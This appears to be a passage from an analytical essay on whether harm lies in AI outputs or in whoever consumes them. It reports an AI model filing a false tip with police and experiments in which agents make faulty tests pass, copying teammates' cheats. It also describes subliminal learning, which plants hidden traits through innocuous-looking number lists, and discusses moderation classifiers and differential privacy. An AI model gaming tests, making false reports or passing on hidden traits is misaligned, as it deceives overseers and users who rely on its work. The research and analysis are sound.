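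Neither Anthropic nor the police could see everything that happened between the model's output and its effect. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, and only then found it in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

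### Number sequences that pass on a trait

Another AI model can read text in a prompt and respond to it, or a developer can train the model on the text, which changes how it responds to other prompts afterwards. Developers often train one model on text that another has written, which is called *distillation*. The model that wrote the text is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student.

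In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect of distillation that they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest without showing it the cat instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat", and even makes enthusiastic cat puns.

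The lists mean nothing to a person, and a spreadsheet would store them as ordinary numbers. They affect only models that train on them, mostly those that started out as the same model as the teacher.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason for this, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. Acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If a developer trains the student to match the teacher on that input, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights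 by about $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to $\Delta$, so the inequality no longer follows.

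The argument shows which way the student moves but not how far, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will end up liking cats. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but putting an instruction in the teacher's prompt doesn't change them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes later work finding that such an instruction acts much like a fixed quantity added to the teacher's internal signals, and that the student learns to add something similar.

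In most experiments with larger models, the starting point also matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers tested whether preferences for three animals would pass between a Qwen model and an OLMo model when one was trained on numbers from the other. The preferences did not pass in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to abilities. Its teacher was good at counting letters and wrote answers to unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model became about 17 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, practically the same as the 9.3% scored by a control student whose teacher had no special skill.

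The lists used in subliminal learning do contain something to detect. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, most of the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. If researchers leave those positions out of the training, most of the transfer disappears. But finding them requires comparing models with different traits, which somebody who has only the lists can't do.

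### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of a popular shortcut in training. The shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. When Nief and colleagues varied the rank, the effect was weak at very low ranks, grew stronger as the rank increased, and then weakened at high ranks. The rank that produced the strongest effect depended on the animal. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

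They also found that the transferred trait can depend on a single sentence in the prompt. They trained one Qwen model with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. When they asked it about animals with that prompt, 98% of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite. When the prompt introduced it as Qwen, about 1% did. A developer who tested the model only with the second prompt would have missed the preference for wolves.

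Tang and colleagues, who worked mainly with small research models from the Pythia family, have since found a counterexample to the claim about LoRA. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the trait passed even when they trained all the weights by the simplest available method. So the shortcut isn't always necessary, though it may well explain what Nief and colleagues saw in larger models. We also can't tell whether it explains the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

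The same experiments weaken the rule about shared starting points. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did. The typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different designs, 14% of students beat every control, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. A shared base makes the effect much stronger, but a developer can't rule out transfer by choosing a student from another family.

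Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only these frequencies, and this still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, though only 5–36% in OLMo models. A statistician could measure the frequencies without knowing anything about the student, but would still not know which animal they would lead the student to favour.

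Testing the student afterwards has its own difficulty, because the trait that arrives may not be the one that the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one favourite from a list of 30 colours, animals or cities, and then measured how training changed the student's probability of naming every item on the list. They scored each pair of a teacher's trait $z$ and a student's answer $z'$ by

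$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right],$$

the average over several questions $q$ of how much the answer gained. A teacher that liked emerald could raise a student's liking for green more than its liking for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons, or 75.3%, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. It was often a close relative of it, such as a similar colour. The pattern appeared across several model families, and also when the teachers wrote Python code or solved school mathematics problems instead of listing numbers. All the students shared a base model with their teachers.

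A preference for emerald is harmless, and none of these experiments shows that a serious fault has spread this way in a commercial product. But they do show that it is hard to certify training data as safe by reading it. A file of numbers can have no effect on anyone who inspects it or on most models, yet change one model in a way that appears only under a particular prompt.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

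Models can also pick up behaviour from text without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading models, about 80% of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code specifically to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by having its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

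Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work. The agents that cheated wrote their own code instead of pasting in their teammate's.

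Here the teammate's code is $o$ and the label is part of $w$. Vaid could therefore hold the output fixed and change only its surroundings, which Bean and colleagues' trial couldn't do. When the file showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged the submissions and let through only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Reviewing each output didn't stop the outputs from influencing the agents that read them.

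Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. In one test, agents working alone saw no cheat, only a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty file and no such sentence. But agents who see a cheat in the file also learn a method that works when every honest method fails, which would explain why so many copied cheats that the file marked as rejected. Both explanations probably account for part of the result.

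Programmers can stop a database from treating a customer's name as a command by sending it separately from the query. Vaid tried something similar in plain English by adding a note that the file only described what teammates had done and was for information only. With the older model gpt-4.1, this reduced cheating from 86% to 80%. An admission that the test was faulty worked better, but its effect depended on the model:

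| Model | Accepted cheat in the file | Same file, with a note that the test is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 61% | 32% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 95% | 81% |

A sentence that halves cheating in one model but barely affects another is less reliable than HTML escaping, which works in every browser that follows the standard.

Warnings also reduced cheating more in the team's chat than in the shared file. When an honest agent posted a warning in the chat, the number of cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. When a similar warning appeared in the file, above the honest agent's code, the number fell only from 81 to 78. Despite a warning in the chat, 82% of agents cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

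To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the rest in 2%. Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments with labels. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

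The experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. No one yet knows how often a cheat would start and spread in a company's own team of agents.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not copy the cheat. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. By the rule for clean samples, its true rate of cheating in this setting could still be as high as 3.5%, or somewhat higher because the 84 cases were repeats of a smaller number of problems. The result also may not hold for other settings or versions. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

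## Whether some outputs are harmful whoever receives them

Most of the outputs discussed so far, such as function calls, reordering rules and lists of numbers, look harmless, so it is easy to accept that their effects depend on the recipient. Slander and images of child abuse are harder cases, because most people would call them harmful whoever receives them. If that is right, premise 3 of the argument fails for such material, and a developer could prevent the harm by ensuring that the system never outputs it.

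### Content harm and action harm

Li and Zhao give this objection a precise form, although their own aim is to show that safety training for chatbots doesn't carry over to agents. They write $\operatorname{out}(a)$ for the text a model emits in response $a$. *Content harm* is then

$$h_c(\operatorname{out}(a)),$$

a function of that text and nothing else. (The subscript stands for "content", not for the consumer $c$.) Their examples are toxicity, defamation, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing. The same disinformation, they write, is equally harmful "whoever asked and whatever system surrounds it". If so, a classifier can learn to recognise content harm from outputs that people have labelled, and a model prevents the harm by refusing to emit the text.

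*Action harm* is a relation between two things. Let $\operatorname{auth}(a)$ be the authority that an action exercises and $A$ the authority that the user granted. The action is over-privileged when

$$\operatorname{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A,$$

that is, when it uses some authority outside the grant. The text contains neither the grant nor the origin of the instruction, so Li and Zhao conclude that no function of the output can decide whether an action is harmful. What they want from an agent is a conjunction of three conditions, $C \land R \land B$. The action accomplishes what the user intended ($C$), stays within the granted authority ($R$) and obeys no planted instruction ($B$).

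The usual safety score measures only whether a model refused malicious requests and complied with benign ones. Suppose two agents each tidy a folder at a user's request, one with a tool limited to that folder and the other with a tool that can reach the whole account. The usual score rates them equally, although only the first satisfies $R$. In tests that Li and Zhao cite, agents kept to the least authority they needed from start to finish in under 15% of requests. Part of the reason is that narrow tools require details such as a folder name, while broad ones often require none and so are easier to call.

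The theory's claim about actions fits the function $H(o, c, w)$ well. Its claim about content implies that for some outputs, $H$ has the same value for every consumer and every state of the world. That is false for a given output if $H$ differs between any two combinations of consumer and world state.

Even before any such test, nobody can tell whether `delete_user(7731)` is content or an action without knowing where it is going. It is content on the engineer's screen and an action in a tool with deletion rights. A chat reply containing an image address is content to the person reading it, and also an action if the chat window fetches the image. The division between the two kinds of harm therefore already depends on facts about the consumer. Li and Zhao list the boundary between content and action among their open problems.

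### Five kinds of content

In their remark about disinformation, Li and Zhao vary who asks and the system around the model, but they don't mention who reads the result. A fair test is to vary the reader and see whether the harm changes.

| Output | Nobody reads it | Reader can't understand it | Reader already knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that a dentist committed fraud | Reputation unchanged | Unchanged, unless the reader passes it on | Little change |
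| Leaked password | Nobody gets in | Nobody gets in, unless the reader passes it on | Nothing new revealed |
| Disinformation | Nobody misled | Nobody misled | Nobody misled, if the reader knows it is false |
| Memorised chapter of a novel | No lost sale | No lost sale | Probably no lost sale |
| Abuse imagery of a real child | Child still wronged, on many views | Child still wronged | Child wronged again |

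The claim about the dentist harms her by changing what patients and colleagues think of her, and it is defamatory only if it is false. If she did commit fraud, the same sentence is accurate and may protect her next patient. Whether she did is a fact about $w$, so a classifier given only the sentence can't determine whether it is defamatory, let alone how much harm it will do.

Secrets are the clearest example of outputs whose harm depends on who receives them. The string `tangerine44` is a secret only if it gives access to something. An assistant that repeats it to an owner who has forgotten it is helping, and once the owner changes the password, the string is harmless to everyone.

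A fact-checker can read a thousand pieces of disinformation without believing any of them. True information can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media has far more effect than false information, 50 times more in the case of vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could use a model that never writes a false sentence, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards. The same summaries could appear word for word in an honest newsletter.

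A model that outputs a memorised chapter can cost the author money if people read the output instead of buying the book. Someone who already owns the book, or who is studying how much models memorise, was not going to buy a copy anyway. If the author asks the model for her own chapter, it is hard to see who loses anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat abuse imagery as problematic regardless of what anyone does with it, and the three tests hardly affect that judgement. A child who appears in such an image has a strong claim to be wronged by its existence, even if nobody ever opens the file. This is the best counterexample to premise 3, at least for anyone who thinks that people can be harmed by things they never learn about. This explanation of the harm fits less well when an image is wholly synthetic and resembles no real child. There are still good reasons to ban such images, for example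 that abusers may show them to children or that they make it harder for the police to find real victims, but those reasons depend on what people do with the images.

### Harm, legal wrong and hazard

Content can seem harmful in itself partly because people confuse harm with legal wrongs. *Harm* means that someone ends up worse off, while a *legal wrong* is a breach of a rule, which can apply even when nobody is harmed. In many countries, copying a chapter onto a disk that nobody opens can infringe copyright, and possessing abuse imagery is a crime even if the owner shows it to nobody. Lawmakers have a practical reason to write rules this way, because it would often be impossible to prove what each recipient did with a file.

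Even so, whether an output is a legal wrong rarely depends on the output alone. The chapter infringes copyright only if the copyright hasn't expired and the person copying it has no licence, which are facts about $w$. Defamation law generally requires that the statement reached someone other than its subject, which is a fact about $c$. Laws against possessing abuse imagery usually make exceptions for police officers who have to handle it as evidence.

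A *hazard* is something that could cause harm in circumstances that may arise. A password in a log file is a hazard before anyone opens the log. One measure of a hazard is the weighted average of $H$ on which nerve-agent instructions scored far above soup recipes:

$$\bar{H}_p(o) = \sum_{c,w} p(c, w)\, H(o, c, w),$$

where $p(c, w)$ is the probability of each combination of consumer and surroundings. For a fixed $p$, this average depends only on the output, which makes it a charitable reading of Li and Zhao's $h_c$. People who label texts as harmful are presumably doing something like it, with a rough picture in mind of who will read them. On this reading content harm is a sensible thing to measure and to train on. But the figure belongs to the output and $p$ together. If a company starts requiring a code from the user's phone as well as a password, the hazard from every password in its logs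 falls, although the logs are the same as before.

### Keys, locks and powdered glass

Philosophers call a property of this kind a *disposition*, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), many philosophers have held that all dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning that two perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature always share them. A disposition is *extrinsic* if duplicates in different surroundings can differ in it.

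Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, argued in 1666 that many supposed powers of objects are relations to other objects. When a smith makes a key to fit a lock, the lock becomes something that this key can open, although the iron in it hasn't changed. The lock likewise gains a power to resist any keys he makes that don't fit.

In 2003 the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick used a modern version of this case to argue that some dispositions are extrinsic. A key can open a certain door until someone changes the lock. The key itself hasn't changed, so its power to open that door must have depended on the lock. In another of her examples, a city stops being vulnerable to air attack when its government builds a perfect defence system outside it.

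Whether an output is harmful seems to depend on the system that receives it. If the same command, `delete_user(7731)`, is sent to both a live database and a test copy, only the one sent to the live database would make a customer lose their account.

Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) rejects McKitrick's conclusion. Park argues that the key never lost its power to open the door, because it would still do so if someone put the old lock back. That power comes from the key's shape and solidity, just as cyanide's power to kill comes from the cyanide itself. By the same reasoning, the city is still vulnerable, because bombs would destroy it if its defences failed. Park would presumably consider both copies of the deletion command equally dangerous, because either would delete the account if it reached the live database.

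This is a reasonable way to talk, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to judge outputs without looking at consumers. Park's version of the power is intrinsic only because its description includes the right lock. The description "would delete an account if it reached a tool with deletion rights and a live database" is true of both copies, and it mentions the tool and the database. The philosophers disagree about whether to put the consumer in the property or in the circumstances, but either way somebody has to find out which consumer is there.

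A related reply is that the test database only *masks* the harm, as packing material protects a glass without making it less fragile. Some philosophers accept that description of the glass, while others say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. People usually use glasses unpacked, which gives us a normal situation to compare with, but a piece of text often has no such situation. An engineer who works with test databases all day might think of the live one as the exception.

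An output whose copies were equally harmful in all surroundings, even those with no consumer, would count against harmfulness being extrinsic. Abuse imagery of a real child comes closest. Text is less likely to provide an example, because even its meaning depends on the reader. An English reader would take the word "gift" on a bottle as an invitation, but a German reader would take it as a warning, because it means "poison" in German.

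The effect of a poison can depend on who takes it. Boyle retells a story about a convent where someone mixed powdered glass into the peas. Two nuns died and a third was close to death, but several others who ate the same dish were unharmed. Boyle attributed the difference partly to the glass ($o$), since large sharp grains cut and fine ones don't, and partly to the nuns ($c$), since some people have a thicker protective lining in the gut.

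Gold dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of acids that the ancient Romans didn't have. On Kaufman's (2006) reading in *Locks, Schlocks, and Poisoned Peas*, Boyle would deny that gold is dissolvable in aqua regia in a world without the acid, but accept that it would dissolve if there were some. The same distinction applies to package names that a model invents. A command to install an unregistered package harms nobody, but it would do harm if a stranger uploaded malware under that name. A developer can therefore correctly judge an output harmless for every system that consumes it today, and the same output can be harmful a year later.

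### Narayanan and Kapoor against O'Keefe

In practice, the question is whether to put safeguards in the model or around it. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against misuse must primarily be outside the model. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, which have had a couple of decades to improve. They think their claim applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents, and they accept that studying the model makes sense when people might rely on wrong answers about law or medicine.

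They grant two exceptions even for misuse: abuse imagery of children and memorised copyrighted text. They originally also listed sexual images of people who haven't consented, but withdrew this example after a reader objected that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They now treat it as a perfect illustration of their rule. But they also say that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off that a company can try to enforce in the model, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

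Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, where he argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system. He thinks that choosing the right place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Once Narayanan and Kapoor have granted their exceptions, they and O'Keefe are mostly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether the model has enough information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, while O'Keefe asks whether a safeguard in the model does more good than harm. The case of sexual images shows that the answers can differ. The model lacks the information, but having it refuse is still worthwhile because little is lost if it also refuses the harmless requests. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor effectively hold O'Keefe's position.

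The remaining disagreement, which is largely empirical, is about the default and about how many cases resemble nudes and how many resemble emails. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor grouped biological weapons with emails. They argued that most questions a would-be attacker asks are about synthetic biology in general, so the only way to ensure that a model doesn't help is for it to refuse to assist with any bioengineering. Someone could accept this argument and still want the model to refuse the few questions that hardly anyone except an attacker asks.

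### Judging by wording and judging by function

A classifier trained on labelled outputs to detect content harm may learn to detect something else, such as the vocabulary that harmful texts tend to contain. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested whether moderation systems respond to a message's wording or to what the sender is doing with it. An insult and a sentence about civil rights, for example, can both contain the word "queer".

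The test sets were public and covered eleven languages, and native speakers had written or checked the cases. Each language had about 140 hateful statements without slurs or swear words, and about 900 harmless statements that resembled hate, such as replies quoting an insult to condemn it. The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The last three are language models that companies use to filter other models.

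The main measure was the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The first column of figures is the average of an individual native speaker's accuracy on the hateful statements and on the harmless ones, which is comparable to this probability.

| Language | Native speakers | Word list | Classifier | Small Qwen3Guard | Larger Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
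|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than native speakers. In English, the word list did worse than guessing, flagging 52.7% of the harmless statements and missing 60.7% of the hateful ones. PolyGuard missed only 0.7% of the hateful English statements but flagged 60.7% of the harmless ones. Larger models were much better in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi.

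Three of the four exceptions were in French, and they reflect the test more than the systems. French annotators themselves labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless statements as hateful, so the standard was low. When readers disagree this much, a classifier has no single value of $h_c$ to learn. Labels for the same text can also change. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning the dialect its author probably wrote in.

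The English result partly supports Li and Zhao, though. Native speakers separated hateful from harmless statements almost perfectly from the text alone. So the text was enough to identify the statements' function, and the systems failed because they relied too much on wording. Better models might close this gap between an output's form and its meaning.

In another example from the same paper, Sabadin and colleagues imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old. It may be the start of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless from an older sibling who is planning a surprise present. The words are identical, so any model that reads only the text, however good, would have to give both messages the same score. They invented this pair and know of no public test set with pairs like it for grooming, coercion or scams, so nobody has measured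 how much such cases matter in practice.

The study also used the three guard models outside their intended job, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. It didn't test any system designed to judge messages by function, so it doesn't show that such a system would do better. All three authors are connected with Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems, so they have an interest in the answer.

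### When the output is a good proxy for harm

Suppose someone has to predict harm from the output alone. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is $\bar{H}_p(o)$, and the error that remains is the variance of $H$ over the contexts. If an output causes one unit of harm in a share $q$ of contexts and none in the rest, that variance is

$$q(1 - q).$$

For a message that would hurt 98% of the people likely to receive it, $q$ is 0.98 and the variance is about 0.02, so the text is a good proxy for the harm. For a deletion command that is as likely to reach a test database as a live one, the variance is 0.25, the maximum. The best prediction is then a harm of half an account, which is always wrong because the actual harm is either zero or one account.

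An output is a good proxy for harm only when nearly all actual consumers would produce that harm. Merely possible consumers don't count, because a programmer can always build a harmful one. A warning on a bottle of cyanide works for almost everyone because human bodies react to the poison so similarly. A warning that a key "opens doors" would be true but useless, because which doors it opens depends on the locks.

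Refusing to produce an output can be right even when the output is a poor proxy for the harm it will cause. If one reader in a million would use a set of weapon instructions to kill 10,000 people, the average harm is 0.01 deaths per reader. The standard deviation is about 10 deaths, so the text is almost no help in predicting what a particular reader will do. Refusing is still right if the instructions' average benefit to other readers doesn't outweigh those 0.01 deaths. The developer has to compare the average harm, $\bar{H}_p(o)$, with the average benefit of the same output, and this comparison can justify refusing requests for nudes but not requests for emails.

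Both averages change when $p$ does. The novices in the laboratory trial gained little from text that they lacked the manual skill to carry out. If a laboratory with robots accepted the same text as orders, a lack of manual skill would no longer limit the harm.

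## What can be guaranteed about an output for every possible recipient

A company that sells a model to strangers doesn't know which consumers its outputs will reach, so it has to guess the probabilities in any average over them. A guarantee that held for every consumer would remove the need to guess. A short proof shows that no such guarantee exists for harm, but there are good ones for how much a recipient can learn from an output.

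### Why two possible outputs are enough

Suppose a system can emit two outputs, $o_1$ and $o_2$, that a consumer can tell apart. Take the worst action that any consumer could carry out in the state of the world $w$, and let $M$ be the harm it does. Now build a consumer $c^*$ that takes this action when it receives $o_1$ and does nothing when it receives $o_2$. For this consumer,

$$H(o_1, c^*, w) = M \quad\text{and}\quad H(o_2, c^*, w) = 0.$$

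If a limit on a system's outputs still allows at least two, a programmer can build $c^*$ from those two. $M$ stays the same because it depends only on what consumers can do. Restricting a system that writes essays to a choice between two words therefore leaves the worst case unchanged.

Even if a system has only one possible output, a consumer could do harm on receiving it, but that harm would happen whatever the system computed. This is true only if the timing of the output is also fixed, because a consumer can react to silence. For example, many machines contain a watchdog timer, which restarts them if their software stops sending a regular signal.

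### A yes/no classifier that opens a valve

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* says that it "doesn't matter how smart the model is" if a system can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Based on the proof, we could test this claim with a more dangerous system that consumes the output.

Suppose a factory controls a steam vent with a model that labels photographs of the surrounding area "clear" or "not clear", and "clear" opens the valve. Someone is near the vent in 1% of the photographs, and the model mislabels 1% of all photographs. If its errors are random, it opens the valve on a person in one photograph out of 10,000. A more capable, adversarial model could make the same number of errors, but only on photographs with a person in them, and so scald someone in one photograph out of 100. The second model does a hundred times as much harm, although both have the same two outputs and are 99% accurate.

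The model's intelligence matters as soon as the consumer of its output can do damage. The post gives the hypothetical example of moving the same model to a rural emergency room, where it recommends diagnoses without a doctor's oversight, and describes this as a completely different safety picture.

### Can a developer ignore contrived consumers?

A guarantee that relies on no customer connecting the model to a dangerous valve is conditional, even if the developer never writes the condition down, because customers can break the condition without any change to the model. People who build real products may find the proof trivial, because nobody sells a device that does the worst thing imaginable on receiving the word "HotDog". The steam vent is a realistic consumer, though, because opening a valve when nobody is nearby is sensible in a factory.

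Sometimes a guarantee follows entirely from an assumption about the consumers. Suppose every consumer of a system's output is a payment program with £100 in its account and no other powers. Then no consumer can lose more than £100, however many different outputs the system can emit.

The proof concerns only the worst case, though. A two-answer system probably does less harm on average than a chatbot, because people can use its answers for fewer things.

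### Limiting what a recipient can learn

The proof works because the harm comes from the consumer. An unconditional guarantee must limit something the consumer can't supply, such as information about a secret. Someone who doesn't know a PIN can't work it out from a text unrelated to it, however clever they are and whatever software they use.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal of this kind for statistical databases, which hold records on individuals and publish facts about groups. His goal was that access to the database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this goal.

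Suppose the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. One recipient knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the database gives that average as 66 inches, this recipient learns that Gross is 64 inches tall. Other readers learn nothing about her. Dwork points out in *Differential Privacy* that this happens even if the database contains no record of Gross, so removing her record would not protect her.

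For any useful database, the general proof constructs a piece of side knowledge like the one about Lithuanian women. In a one-bit version, the secret is whether a woman named Ann has diabetes, and the database will reveal whether most of a hospital's older patients smoke. Beforehand, the recipient considers both answers to the smoking question equally likely. Someone who knows both facts then tells the recipient either "Ann has diabetes if most of those patients smoke, and otherwise not" or the reverse, whichever is correct. The hint alone doesn't change the odds that Ann has diabetes, but once the database answers the smoking question, the recipient knows her diagnosis.

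For a secret $y$ of $\ell$ bits, Dwork and Naor extract a string $r$ of $\ell$ nearly random bits from the facts that the database publishes. The hint is $y \oplus r$, which means $y$ with some of its bits flipped according to $r$. A recipient who has the database can calculate $r$ and flip the bits back. A recipient who has only the hint can do little better than guess. The difference between their chances of finding the secret is at least

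$$1 - (\gamma + \mu + \eta + 2^{-\ell}).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the chance that the database holds no secret of the right length, $\mu$ is an upper bound on the chance of finding the secret without a hint, and $\eta$ measures how far $r$ is from perfectly random. If each is 1% and the secret has 20 bits, access to the database raises the recipient's chance of finding the secret by about 97 percentage points.

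Adding noise to the published figures doesn't solve the problem. Dwork and Naor extend the proof to this case with a method that extracts the same $r$ from slightly different versions of the figures.

Encryption can protect a secret from outsiders because the intended reader has a key that an eavesdropper lacks. A public database cannot separate its legitimate users from the people it needs to keep out in this way, because they may be the same people. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They concede that the recipient in their proof is "arguably contrived", much like the consumer $c^*$, and they recommend a different guarantee rather than giving up on privacy.

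### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* compares what happens when a person's record is in the data with what happens when it isn't. A randomised procedure $K$, which takes a data set and produces an output, has this property at level $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

for every set of outputs $S$ and every two data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one person's record. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is 1.105. If an insurer that consults the output would refuse Gross cover with a probability of 2% without her record in the data, including it can raise that probability to at most 2.21%.

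Social scientists used a procedure of this kind long before the theory existed, to ask people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each participant flips a coin in private. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has done it says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that the person did it, but the researchers can still estimate how many people did. If 35% of a large group say "yes", about 20% have done it.

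Some randomness is unavoidable. If a procedure without randomness gives different outputs for some data sets, there must be two data sets that differ in only one record and produce different outputs. A recipient who knew all the other records could then work out that one.

Dwork's method for publishing numbers adds random noise in proportion to the largest change one person could make to the answer. One person can change a count of patients with diabetes by at most one, so setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 requires noise of about ten patients on average. That much noise hardly matters for a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of six useless.

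The guarantee holds whatever the recipient does with the output afterwards. Let $f$ be any procedure that a recipient applies to it, such as a statistical analysis or a long conversation with an AI model, without further access to the records. For any set of results $S$, let $T$ be the set of outputs that $f$ turns into a result in $S$. Then

$$\Pr[f(K(D_1)) \in S] = \Pr[K(D_1) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_2) \in T] = e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[f(K(D_2)) \in S].$$

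The middle step is the definition applied to $T$. If $f$ is randomized, one can treat it as a random choice among deterministic procedures, and the inequality holds for each of them. The proof uses no facts about $f$, so it also covers software that doesn't exist yet.

The same reasoning even gives a limit on harm. If the consumer and its surroundings are the same in both cases, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(K(D_1), c, w)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[H(K(D_2), c, w)].$$

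This holds for every $c$ and $w$, and it is consistent with the proof with two outputs because the right-hand side can be as large as you like. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a man it knows to be a smoker. The study costs him money, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Differential privacy guarantees only that his taking part made little difference.

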